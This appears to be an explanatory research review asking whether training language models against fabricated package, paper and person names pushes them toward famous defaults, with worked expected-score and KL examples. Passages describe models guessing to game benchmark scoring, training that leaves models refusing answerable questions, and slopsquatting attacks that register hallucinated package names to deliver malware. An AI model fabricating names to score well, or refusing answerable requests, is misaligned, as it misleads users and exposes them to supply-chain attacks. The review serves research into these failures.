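# Does Training Against Invented Names Push Language Models Toward Popular Defaults?

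## Invented names, popular names and how training penalizes invention

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, often have to name things, such as a software package to install, a paper to cite or an expert to consult. Sometimes they name something that doesn't exist. Developers train models not to do this, but the training might also make models avoid real but little-known names and default to famous ones.

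Suppose a developer asks for Python packages that provide a convenient interface to the tools of ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered this request. The model named some real packages, such as cffi and iris, and two that do not exist, ecmwfr and pyeawr. Cffi is a well-known general tool for calling C code from Python, so the developer would still have most of the work to do. A better answer might be a small package that one forecaster wrote for exactly this data and few others have installed. The model can therefore name a well-known general package, an obscure one that fits the request, or one that does not exist.

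A *fabricated name* is a model's name for a package, paper, person or product that does not exist. The *tail* is the many real items that people rarely use, cite or mention, as opposed to the few famous ones. Software has a very long tail. In *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) counted 604,814 packages in PyPI, the main public registry for Python, and about 3.4 million in npm, its JavaScript counterpart. Researchers choose where the tail begins. For academic papers, Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, defined the tail as papers with 2 to 49 citations and drew well-known papers for comparison from those with at least 1,000.

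### Why models invent names

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a vast body of text. This teaches it both how names look and which names exist, but how they look is far easier to learn. Package names tend to join short descriptive words, so a new combination looks right whether or not anyone has published it. Sometimes the source of the error is clear. For example, Python code imports Google's Protocol Buffers library as google.protobuf, so a model may tell the user to install "google-protobuf", which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *PackMonitor* is not on the registry's list. Few fabricated names are misspellings. Of the 76,489 distinct fabricated Python names that Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) collected in *We Have a Package for You!*, only 13.4% were within two character changes of a real name, and nearly half were six or more changes away.

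Which names exist is harder to learn because no rule determines it. The training text has to contain the name, and it contains each rare name only a few times or not at all. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text to estimate the share that never appear, since many facts seen only once suggest that many more remain unseen. Where facts follow no pattern, this estimate is also a rough lower bound on how often a well-calibrated model will state falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that answer prompts and may decline to answer. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the paper expects a model to invent at least 20% of birthdays after pretraining. Package names do follow patterns, so the bound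 fits them only loosely, but the pressure to invent is the same.

Limited memory adds to the problem. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study an idealized model that must tell true claims from false ones without enough memory to store all the true ones exactly. Under the usual training loss, the best use of that memory is to give high confidence to every true claim and to some false ones. Eliminating those false ones takes much more memory unless the model forgets or refuses more of the true ones. The proof treats all facts as interchangeable, so it doesn't show whether the model would forget or refuse obscure facts first.

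Later training often makes fabrication worse. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for *abstention*, which means declining to give a name or saying one is unsure. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore gets a tenth of a point on average, while abstaining gets nothing. Naboulsi compared open models at successive stages of training on questions whose answer was a real but obscure work. The estimated share of answers with a fabricated reference rose from 4.8% before the later stages to 56.7% after them. Part of that rise occurred because the early models rarely cited anything, so they had few chances to fabricate a reference. One of them gave a reference in 5.3% of its answers, and its finished version did so in 76%.

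### What a fabricated name can do

In software, invented names create a security risk. Krishna and colleagues describe a developer who asks for code to store passwords safely and receives a program that loads "securehashlib", a package that does not exist. Anyone can register an unclaimed name in a public registry, so an attacker who notices that the model keeps inventing this one can publish a package under it that works but also steals passwords. The attack depends on the model repeating the name. When Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced fabricated packages and reran each one ten times, 43% of the names appeared every time. In July 2026 Kovacs reported, in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, that researchers had used invented names to run code remotely through popular AI assistants.

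The harm from a fabricated citation is harder to notice, because the citation appears to support a claim as well as a real one would unless the reader looks it up. A model can also attribute an invented work to a real person. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, none of them correct.

### Training against fabricated names

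In this report, a *fabrication penalty* is any training signal that lowers the probability of fabricated names. It requires a *checker*, which determines whether a name is real. The checker can be a registry lookup, a database search or another model.

A checker that only looks up whether a package exists can pass the wrong one. A model asked for a Python tool that extracts tables from PDF files may suggest "tabula" when the developer wanted tabula-py. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, found that tabula exists but formats text tables, has nothing to do with PDFs and had its last release in 2012. A lookup would also pass a malicious package that an attacker had registered under a name that a model had once invented, so Liu and colleagues count a package as real only if it had a release before the model's training data ends.

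Papers are even harder to verify because no single registry lists them all. Naboulsi found that database searches agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because a failed search could mean either that the work did not exist or that the databases did not cover it. A second model with web access then rechecked the doubtful cases. A checker that marks unindexed works as fabricated directly penalizes obscure real names.

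The simplest way to train a model with a checker is to fine-tune it on outputs that have passed the check. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues took answers that models had already produced, deleted every fabricated package and fine-tuned two of the models on the remaining 560,000 samples. In DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, the fabricated share of package names fell from 16.14% to 2.66%, but the score on a standard coding test also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%. The method raises the probability of the real names in the samples, which models were already giving, and does not explicitly penalize fabricated names.

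Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of examples. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, the checker scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. *ATTRICITE* (2026), a small model that searches for the paper a passage is citing, makes eight attempts per passage and scores 1 for the right paper and 0 otherwise. If two attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, and training makes the two above that average more likely and the six below it less likely. A *KL penalty* penalizes the model for moving away from its original distribution of outputs. Researchers usually write the penalty's strength as β, and a large β keeps the model close to that distribution.

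The effect of training depends on what the reward measures. *ATTRICITE* has to find the right paper, while one part of the reward in *DR Tulu* (2025), a system for research reports, measures only the fraction of cited source labels that match a stored source. Four matches out of five score 0.8, whether the sources are famous or unknown, and a report that cites nothing scores zero on this part. The reward for abstaining also matters. *TruthRL* (2025) tried −0.5, 0 and +0.5, and zero worked best because the negative reward increased fabrication and the positive one made the model abstain too often. However, *KARL* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, describes models trained with methods of this type as still prone to refusing questions they could answer.

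The remaining approach is unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing particular outputs. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) have a model write code and list the packages it needs, then look up each package in a saved copy of PyPI. Training makes the fabricated names less likely and the real ones more likely, while keeping the surrounding text close to its original form. The researchers repeat this process with new outputs, and reword the prompts once the old ones stop producing fabrications. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on reworded versions of prompts they had chosen for being hard, and the share of package names that were fabricated fell from 21.23% to 2.56%.

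In one of their examples, a request about Python web frameworks, the fabricated names wsgi and asgi faded out, while two real ones, uvicorn and wsgiref, rose from near zero to near certainty. This is a single prompt, but it shows that the freed probability need not be spread proportionally across real names.

Liu and colleagues combine similar pushes in what they call model editing, which changes only a few parts of the network. When they removed the term that rewards real packages, the share of answers containing at least one real package dropped from 82% to 15%. Fabrications also nearly vanished, because the model had almost stopped naming packages. A low fabrication rate can therefore result either from more accurate naming or from the model naming few packages at all.

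### Fixes applied at use

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and intervene when someone uses it. One way is retrieval, which looks up relevant material and adds it to the prompt. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues tested a version that searched notes on the 20,000 most popular Python packages and supplied the five closest matches, so it offered no help with packages outside that set.

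Restricted decoding is stricter. A model writes a name in pieces, and PackMonitor blocks any next piece that could not lead to a name on an approved list. It works only inside installation commands, where it reduces fabricated packages to zero without any training. Users may see famous names more often with either fix, but neither changes the model's own tendencies, which are the subject of the dispute. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues note a practical advantage of training, which is that its effect persists where no checker is running.

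### The question in numbers

In a hypothetical example, a model answers a set of requests with 100 names before training. Of these, 60 are famous, 20 are obscure but real, and 20 are fabricated. The relevant measure is the *tail share among real names*, which is the fraction of real names that are obscure. Here it is 20 out of 80, or 25%.

| Per 100 names | Famous | Obscure but real | Fabricated | Tail share among real names |
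|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 20 | 20 | 25% |
| Training only removes fabricated names | 75 | 25 | 0 | 25% |
| Training also narrows the model | 92 | 8 | 0 | 8% |

In the second row, famous names rise from 60% to 75% of the list and obscure names from 20% to 25%, because the fabricated names are gone. The ratio of famous to obscure names is still three to one, so the model has not turned conservative, though someone comparing the two lists might well think it had.

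The third row shows a different kind of change. If famous names had taken all 20 of the freed places, the result would be 80 and 20. To reach 92 and 8, the model must also have dropped 12 obscure names that it used to give. *Narrowing* means a fall in the tail share among real names, or in the number of different real names that a model gives. The definition includes the second measure because 25 obscure answers could be 25 different packages or one package 25 times.

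Abstention complicates the count, but the same principle applies. If the model replaced its 20 fabricated names with "I don't know" and kept its other answers, the tail share would stay at 25%.

Nobody disputes the change in the second row, which is arithmetic, but there are three views on the third row. One is that fabrication penalties do narrow models, because they make any unfamiliar name a risk and a famous one a safe choice. Another is that they only remove inventions, leaving something close to a *filtered model*, which is the original with its fabricated answers removed and the rest scaled up in proportion. The last is that a shift toward well-known defaults is the right result. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues lean this way when they suggest that code-writing models keep to a smaller list of well-known packages.

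## The view that penalties push models toward famous names

Training text mentions obscure names less often than famous ones, so a model usually has lower confidence that an obscure name is real. On this view, when training penalizes fabrication, the model can raise its score by dropping obscure names, including some real ones.

### How a penalty changes the best answer

Suppose a user asks for a package and the model has two candidates. An obscure package fits the request perfectly, which is worth 1 point, but the model is only 70% sure it exists. A famous package fits less well, which is worth 0.7 points, but the model is 98% sure it exists. A nonexistent package earns nothing. The obscure package scores slightly higher on average, with 0.7 × 1 = 0.70 points compared with 0.98 × 0.7 = 0.686 for the famous one.

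Now the developer adds a penalty of 1 point for a fabricated name. The obscure package has a 30% chance of incurring it, so its expected score drops to 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. The famous package has only a 2% chance, so its expected score drops to 0.686 − 0.02 = 0.666, which is now well above the obscure package's.

| Scoring rule | Obscure package | Famous package | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.70 | 0.686 | Obscure |
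| Penalty of 1 | 0.40 | 0.666 | Famous |
| Penalty of 1, and the model knows the obscure package exists | 1.00 | 0.666 | Obscure |
| Penalty of 1, and any real name earns 1 point | 0.40 | 0.96 | Famous |

In general, a name with value v and probability p of being real has an expected score of p × v − λ(1 − p), where λ is the size of the penalty. Here the two packages tie when λ is 0.05, so even a very light penalty reverses the choice, partly because their scores were so close without one. If the famous package were worth less than about 0.43, the obscure one would score higher even with the full penalty. The penalty therefore matters most when the famous name is a tolerable substitute for the obscure one.

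The third row of the table shows that the penalty depends on the model's uncertainty, not on obscurity itself. If the model is certain that the obscure package exists, the penalty doesn't count against naming it. The obscure package is still the better choice as long as the model assigns more than about an 83% probability to its existence. How far a penalty narrows the range of names a model uses therefore depends on how well the model can distinguish real obscure names from invented ones.

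In the last row, the checker rewards any name that exists, whether or not it fits the request. This reward always favors the name the model is surer of, which will nearly always be the famous one. Removing the penalty wouldn't help, because the scores would still be 0.70 and 0.98. If the model were certain of both names, they would tie, even if one fit better.

Suppose that 100 requests look like this one and that the model's confidence is accurate. The best policy produces 70 obscure real names and 30 fabricated ones without a penalty, and 98 famous names and 2 fabricated ones with it. The tail share among real names falls from 100% to zero, whereas a filtered model would have kept all 70 obscure names. The 30 users who would have received an invented package are better off, but most of the other 70 get a worse package because the model can't identify their requests in advance.

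This calculation finds the answer with the highest average reward, but reinforcement learning may stop well short of always giving it. A writing experiment offers indirect evidence that the incentive is real. In *HARPO* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a reward only for avoiding hallucination. Its hallucination rate reached 0.72%, the lowest in the comparison, but its creative-writing score fell from 16.95% to 9.74%, and this kind of training quickly led to shorter, risk-averse answers. The researchers' own method also rewarded good writing, but only in answers that a judge model considered free of hallucination. It improved writing scores over the original models and lowered the hallucination rates that the judge reported. The experiment didn't count names, but its results are consistent with a difference between rewarding only safety and rewarding quality as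 well.

### Names the model has never seen

Several theorems reach related conclusions without assuming any reward. The bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* applies to calibrated models, which means that the statements a model produces with a given probability turn up about that often in real text. In simplified form, the bound is:

fabrication rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small terms

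The small terms shrink as the training set grows and as possible falsehoods outnumber facts. The proof rests on facts missing from the training text. A calibrated model must assign unseen statements about as much probability as they have in real text. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

Miscalibration has a minus sign in this formula, so a model can fabricate less by becoming less calibrated. The paper cites OpenAI's GPT-4, whose later training reduced hallucination but also made its confidence on a multiple-choice exam less accurate. A model could make this trade by, for example, giving too little probability to rare facts. However, the formula does not reliably predict exact amounts. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tried to treat it as an equation and found that the coefficients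 varied widely with the type of model, its capacity and the data.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that the argument doesn't depend on calibration. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements absent from its training data. Under the same assumptions about facts, a model that innovates, calibrated or not, almost certainly hallucinates too, so the only way to avoid hallucination completely is never to produce anything new. Suppose there are a million plausible names that the model has never seen, of which at most 1,000 are real, and nothing in the training data makes one likelier than another. Each then has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real. If the model draws 10% of its answers from this group, at least 9.99% of its answers will be fabricated on average, whether it spreads those answers across many names or always gives the same one.

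The example doesn't strongly support the view that penalties narrow models. In it, when a model gives up unseen names, the real names it loses make up at most 0.01% of its answers, because nearly everything it gives up was fabricated. A package counts as seen if the training text mentions it even once, however obscure it is. Kalai and colleagues also note that a model that only repeats error-free training text makes no errors. Such a model could name every obscure package it had read about. Explaining why a penalty would make it lose those names requires another factor, such as the limited memory that Guo and Li study.

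### Validity against breadth

Another group of theorems concerns how much of the truth a careful learner can cover. This work began with *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024), which studies a game between an algorithm and an adversary. A language here is any infinite set of strings. Both players know a possibly infinite list of candidate languages, and the adversary secretly chooses one as the target. It then reveals the target's strings one by one, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each example, the algorithm must produce a string it hasn't been shown. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to the target. It gets no feedback on whether its answers are right. If the target is the set of real names, an answer outside the target is a fabricated name.

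Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm succeeds for every countable list, meaning any list whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3, .... This was surprising because Gold and Angluin had shown that, for most such lists, no algorithm can identify the target language. The new algorithm doesn't need to identify the target because it can choose a safe answer. Suppose the candidates are all whole numbers, the even numbers and the multiples of four, and the examples so far are 4, 8 and 20. All three candidates still fit. The algorithm outputs 24, which is right in every case, rather than 6, which would be wrong if the target were the multiples of four.

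With an infinite list, smaller and smaller candidates may keep fitting the examples. The algorithm moves down through these nested sets, and eventually each set it uses lies inside the target, but by then it may be drawing from only a very small part of the target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compared this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output. They left open whether every successful algorithm must give up breadth.

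Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, answered the question for a strict definition of breadth, under which the algorithm must eventually be able to produce every string of the target that it hasn't been shown, and nothing outside the target. They draw the examples at random instead of letting an adversary order them. For any list of candidates on which Gold and Angluin's problem is unsolvable, they proved that no generator that builds its output piece by piece, as today's language models do, can meet both requirements. They did this by showing that such a generator could be used to solve the unsolvable problem. If it could produce exactly the strings in the target, one could use it to check whether any given string belongs there. That would rule out candidates that are too large, which correct examples alone can never do, and so would reveal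 the target. The result still holds when the generator may miss a finite number of strings, if its range of outputs must eventually stop changing.

Kalavasis and colleagues show that full breadth without errors becomes possible for every countable list when the learner also sees strings labeled as wrong. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, found that a detector trained only on correct statements faces the same obstacle as Gold and Angluin's learner, but can succeed for every countable list if it also sees labeled errors. A fabrication penalty is a source of such labels, which suggests that penalties could relieve the conflict between avoiding hallucination and keeping breadth, if they label names correctly.

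Less demanding definitions of breadth also reduce the conflict. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) requires the algorithm to cover only a positive fraction of the target, and shows that it can do so and still eventually stop making errors. To measure the fraction, one lists the target's strings in order, finds the share of the first n that the algorithm ever produces, and takes the lowest level to which this share keeps returning as n grows. According to *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), the original algorithm scores zero on some targets, but a better one can guarantee one half. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the game's rules, rather than the algorithm's caution, let the adversary take turns with it and claim about half of the strings first.

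Average coverage can hide gaps, since a model might name half of all packages but almost none for meteorology. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore measure the worst coverage in any sufficiently large region of the target. When the strings lie along a line, the best possible guarantee ranges from zero to one half, depending on the list of candidates.

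Their explanation is that smaller candidates divide the target into layers, and strings in an outer layer become safe only once the adversary has ruled out the candidate inside it. The adversary can claim the first string in each layer, so the algorithm can count on at most half of each layer, rounded down. If ten neighboring strings belong to one layer, it gets five. If they form two layers of five, it gets four, and if each string is its own layer, it gets none. A niche in which evidence for one name has no bearing on the next would resemble that last case. When strings vary along several dimensions, as texts do in a language model's internal representation, there may be no algorithm that is best for every target, in which case a designer has to choose which targets to favor.

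### What a few errors can buy

*A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the algorithm may keep making mistakes. Each string has a deadline based on its rank, and producing it late earns no credit. For some lists, every algorithm guaranteed to eventually stop making errors has zero coverage, however late the deadlines are. If the algorithm may keep making errors at a rate that shrinks toward zero, it can reach the optimal coverage of one half, as long as the deadlines grow faster than in proportion to rank.

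The proof uses nested languages, each covering a vanishing share of the largest one. For a long time, the adversary shows strings from a small language, and an algorithm that avoids errors has to stay inside that language in case it is the target. By the time the adversary reveals more, the deadlines for many other strings have passed. An algorithm can avoid this problem by occasionally risking a guess outside the small language. If the string ranked i is due by step i², for example, the number of errors by step t must grow at least as fast as the square root of t, which is 100 at step 10,000. The theorem gives only this growth rate, not the exact number of errors. Of all these results, it comes closest to the claim that a complete ban on fabricated names keeps a model from producing some real ones.

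More errors don't always bring more breadth, however. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) study uncountable collections of languages. For any error rate above zero and any coverage up to one half, they construct a collection that an algorithm can generate only by making errors at that rate or higher. The algorithm can reach the chosen coverage at that rate, but making more errors can't increase its coverage. In another collection, coverage stays at zero whatever the error rate. A developer therefore can't assume that a weaker penalty will bring back obscure names.

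### Which names the theorems apply to

Software packages are a poor match for the game. The game's target must be infinite so that the algorithm never runs out of new strings, but a package registry is finite. The algorithm can't check whether a string belongs to the target, while a checker can look a package up. Repeating an example also earns no credit in the game, but a user who wants a package is usually well served by a name from the training text. A model with enough memory could learn the whole registry and never have to choose between inventing names and leaving real ones out. The theorems therefore don't show that a penalty must narrow the range of packages a model names.

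The training method also matters. Fine-tuning on checked outputs uses only correct names, so it is closer to the game than reinforcement learning or unlearning, which also use fabricated ones. Even so, choosing those outputs already required identifying which names were false.

One difficulty does carry over to finite lists of candidates. Evidence on one topic may not help with another. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with two languages that agree on every string beginning with "a". Among strings beginning with "b", one language contains those of odd length and the other those of even length. No number of examples beginning with "a" will show how to answer a prompt that begins with "b". Similarly, a model may have read about thousands of web frameworks and still not know which packages exist for a rare weather-data format. The expected-score example applies to such a request, because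 the model is sure of the general names but not the specialized ones.

Academic papers fall in between, since they are finite in number but harder to look up reliably than packages. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* argues that most papers appear several times in training text, because authors list them on their websites and several indexes include them. The bound based on facts seen only once in training would then require few invented references, and the paper suggests limited model capacity as another possible cause of them.

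The theorems are most informative about names that no one has listed and that appear at most once in the training text. These might include local specialists, products from small workshops, or tools used only within a single laboratory. Developers often can't look up such names, and checkers can't reliably identify wrong ones. Much like the algorithm in the game, the model has little more than scattered correct examples to learn from.

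## The view that penalties only remove invented names

A checker tests only whether a name is real, so an obscure package that exists earns the same reward as a famous one, even if the model was only 70% sure of it. On this view, training produces something close to the filtered model, in which real names keep their original proportions, and any preference for famous names was already present in the original model.

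### The best policy under a penalty

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out what this kind of training aims for. For a given request, the original model gives each possible answer y a probability a(y). The checker returns v(y) = 1 if the answer is real and 0 if it is fabricated. Training looks for the distribution q with the highest value of

average of v(y) − β × KL(q ‖ a)

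The second term is the KL penalty. KL(q ‖ a) is the average of log(q(y)/a(y)) over answers y drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as q moves away from a. Without it, every distribution containing only real names would score exactly 1, so always giving the same famous package would score the same as choosing among hundreds of real ones.

With the penalty, there is a single best distribution:

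p(y) = a(y) × exp(v(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of a(y) × exp(v(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since v(y) equals β × log(exp(v(y)/β)), we can combine it with the logarithm in the KL penalty and rewrite the quantity to maximize as β × log Z − β × KL(q ‖ p). The first term doesn't depend on q, and KL(q ‖ p) is smallest when q equals p, so p is the best choice.

The formula multiplies the probability of every real name by exp(1/β), leaves the probabilities of fabricated names unchanged, and then divides everything by Z. These factors cancel when comparing two real names, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same at every β. As β approaches zero, the total probability of fabricated names also approaches zero, and the distribution approaches the filtered model.

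Suppose the 60 famous names, 20 obscure ones and 20 fabricated ones in the earlier example are all answers to a single request. With β = 0.5, the factor exp(1/β) is about 7.39, so the weights become 443 for famous names, 148 for obscure ones and 20 for fabricated ones, out of 611. The fabricated share falls from 20% to about 3.3%.

| β | Famous | Obscure but real | Fabricated | Tail share among real names |
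|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| 1 | 68.7% | 22.9% | 8.4% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 72.5% | 24.2% | 3.3% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 74.7% | 24.9% | 0.5% | 25% |
| Approaching 0 | 75% | 25% | 0% | 25% |

A heavier penalty doesn't change the last column. Scoring fabricated names −1 instead of 0 doubles the gap between real and fabricated names, which has the same effect as halving β. In the earlier expected-score example, a penalty of this size made the famous package the better choice because the model had to choose one name without knowing whether it existed. Here the checker looks up each name and rewards it separately, so an obscure real name never gets the penalty. The two views therefore disagree about whether a model learns from the penalty which names are fabricated or learns to avoid unfamiliar names in general.

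Because the formula applies to each request separately, the tail share over many requests can still change. Suppose a common request yields 90 famous names and 10 obscure ones, while a niche request yields 10 famous, 30 obscure and 60 fabricated. Before training, 40 of the 140 real names are obscure, or 29%. The filtered model answers the niche request with 25 famous names and 75 obscure ones, so 85 of its 200 names are obscure, or 42.5%. If models invent most on requests whose real names are mostly obscure, an ideal penalty would raise the tail share.

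### Why the filtered model is the closest one

Of all the distributions that contain no fabricated names, the filtered model is the closest to the original. Let A be the total probability that the original model gives to real names, which is 0.8 in the example. The filtered model gives each real name a probability of a(y)/A. For any distribution q that contains only real names, it follows that

KL(q ‖ a) = KL(q ‖ filtered model) + log(1/A)

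The last term is the same for every such q. It is the minimum penalty for giving up invented names, about 0.22 in the example. The other term is zero only if q is the filtered model itself. The total is about 0.32 for a narrowed model with 92 famous names and 8 obscure ones, and 0.51 for one that gives only famous names, assuming that the proportions within each group stay the same. Narrowing therefore adds to the KL penalty without increasing the checker's reward.

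Some developers leave out the KL penalty, but the result may still hold without it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) show in *RL's Razor* that a standard form of reinforcement learning with a 0-or-1 reward ends at the fully correct distribution closest to the starting model, among those the model can represent. Their theorem assumes, among other conditions, that the set of answers is finite and that the model can represent any mixture of two distributions it can represent separately. This happens because the model learns from its own answers. Sampling from a model and discarding the wrong answers produces exactly its filtered version, and each round of training moves the model toward the filtered version of its current distribution.

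Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods of training a 3-billion-parameter model on science questions. The two that used the model's own fresh answers changed the model less, at the same accuracy, than the two that used answers from elsewhere. Adding a penalty for wrong answers made little difference. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) similarly attributes reinforcement learning's tendency to preserve older skills to fresh answers, not to the KL penalty. Neither paper counted names, but both suggest that training on a model's own fresh answers changes it less than fine-tuning on a fixed set of outside examples.

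Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested a similar method on the open model Qwen3-8B in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their checker compared each response with web documents and scored it 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. They also added a KL penalty. Training reduced the average number of factual claims in the model's biographies from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model also learned to abstain on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test that includes many little-known subjects. When the researchers required an answer to every question, accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training.

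This is close to what the filtered model would do, though the counts don't show whether the surviving claims were as obscure as before. A model could replace an obscure fact with a well-known one and keep the same total. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if the score on any of their general tests, including the one that required answers to PopQA, fell by more than 10%, which partly guaranteed that accuracy wouldn't fall far.

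### A preference that comes from the training text

If penalties don't change the balance between famous and obscure names, the preference for famous ones must come from somewhere else. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, traced it to the text models first learn from. They used OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public, and counted how often 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products appeared in that text. They then asked two OLMo models which item in a pair was more popular, and turned the answers into rankings. For the larger model, the correlation between these rankings and the counts averaged 0.795, where 1 would mean an identical order, but it was only 0.31 among the rarest items.

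*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found the preference in every model family tested on multiple-choice questions, and in Qwen2.5 models across a 64-fold range of sizes. The paper suggests that differences between families reflect their training text.

Both results fit the view but don't establish it. Mozafari and colleagues tested models that had already gone through later training, and asked them to judge popularity rather than make recommendations. A penalty can also strengthen a preference that began in the training text.

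### Bringing up rare answers

A stronger version of the view is that training can make models give more obscure names than before. It relies on the difference between what a model has stored and what it can produce when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when shown the passage leading up to it, and as recalled if the model could also answer ordinary questions about it.

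Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. When it answered without reasoning first, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least-visited. Most of the gap between popular and obscure facts was therefore in recall, which later training might improve. But even a little-visited Wikipedia page covers a fairly prominent subject, and facts about the least-used packages may be stored far less often.

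In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning improves recall. They trained three open models to answer factual questions briefly, without writing out any reasoning. For each training question, a model produced five answers, and a larger model scored each one 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Training included a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001). The researchers removed any test question that asked for a fact in the training set, so a model couldn't improve simply by memorizing answers. On a sample of 200 answers, the scoring model agreed with human reviewers 92% of the time and never accepted an answer they rejected.

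The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly before and after training. Natural Questions covers general knowledge, and SimpleQA is deliberately difficult.

| Model | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2 → 46.4 | 23.5 → 31.4 | 5.4 → 4.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 3.6 → 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4 → 34.1 | 17.0 → 22.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

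On Natural Questions, ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers changed accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. On PopQA, fine-tuning did almost as well as reinforcement learning, so the gain specific to reinforcement learning wasn't on the test with the most obscure subjects.

To find out where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from the original models. Of the test questions that a model had first answered wrongly, training fixed about 52% of those whose correct answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the samples, and 6% to 13% of those whose correct answer had never appeared. On Natural Questions, one or two attempts after training often did as well as 16 or 32 attempts before it. With 256 attempts, the original models nearly matched the trained ones, which suggests they could already produce most of these answers, but very rarely.

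The most useful training questions were those whose answers appeared in none of the 128 samples. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain on average. Training on an equally large set of questions that the models usually answered correctly produced only 31%.

This is possible because a correct answer that doesn't appear in the samples may still have a small probability. If it has a 1 in 500 chance of appearing in each sample, 128 samples will miss it 77% of the time. Training went through the questions eight times and sampled five answers to each question every time. Those 40 attempts would include the correct answer about 8% of the time even if the model never improved. When it appears, it is usually the only correct answer in its group of five, so training makes it more likely next time.

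This is consistent with the claim that training keeps the ratios between real names fixed, because a factual question usually has one right answer, and filtering out the wrong ones would raise its probability to 100% however rare it was. A request for a package often has several real answers. If the checker accepts only packages that fit the request, an obscure package that is the only good match should become more likely in the same way, but if it accepts any package that exists, a famous one remains more likely than the obscure one.

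An answer that a model rarely gives can also be well documented. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, trained two models on rare facts and tested them on other facts that appeared often in training text but that the models had failed to recall. Accuracy rose from zero to 10.1% in one model and 7.05% in the other, compared with less than 1% for ordinary fine-tuning. Because the recovered facts were common in training text, the experiment shows better access to stored knowledge but doesn't show better access to obscure facts.

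The method produced no meaningful improvement on SimpleQA, where the models started with about 4% to 5% accuracy. If all five answers to a question are wrong, they all score zero, so none is better than average and the model learns nothing about the right answer. SimpleQA also had the smallest training set, with 2,000 questions compared with 10,000 for Natural Questions, which may have contributed. Many obscure packages could likewise have too low a probability for the model to produce them during training.

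### What the view assumes

The argument depends on an exact checker. If the checker wrongly rejected half of the obscure names in the 60/20/20 example, training would push the model toward 60 famous names for every 10 obscure ones, and the tail share would fall to 14%. The checker must also score all real names equally, because extra credit for some of them would change the ratios.

The model has to be able to lower the probability of each fabricated name without lowering that of similar real names. It also has to generalize to requests outside its training data. Dymetman argues that when a model can't represent the filtered distribution, a small β can push it toward just a few valid answers.

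Training also needs enough samples, because it can reward only the names that the model produces. A name with a 1% chance of appearing will be missing from about 95% of groups of five answers. For the balance to hold, such a name must not become less likely during the updates in which it never appears.

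## The view that well-known defaults are the safer result

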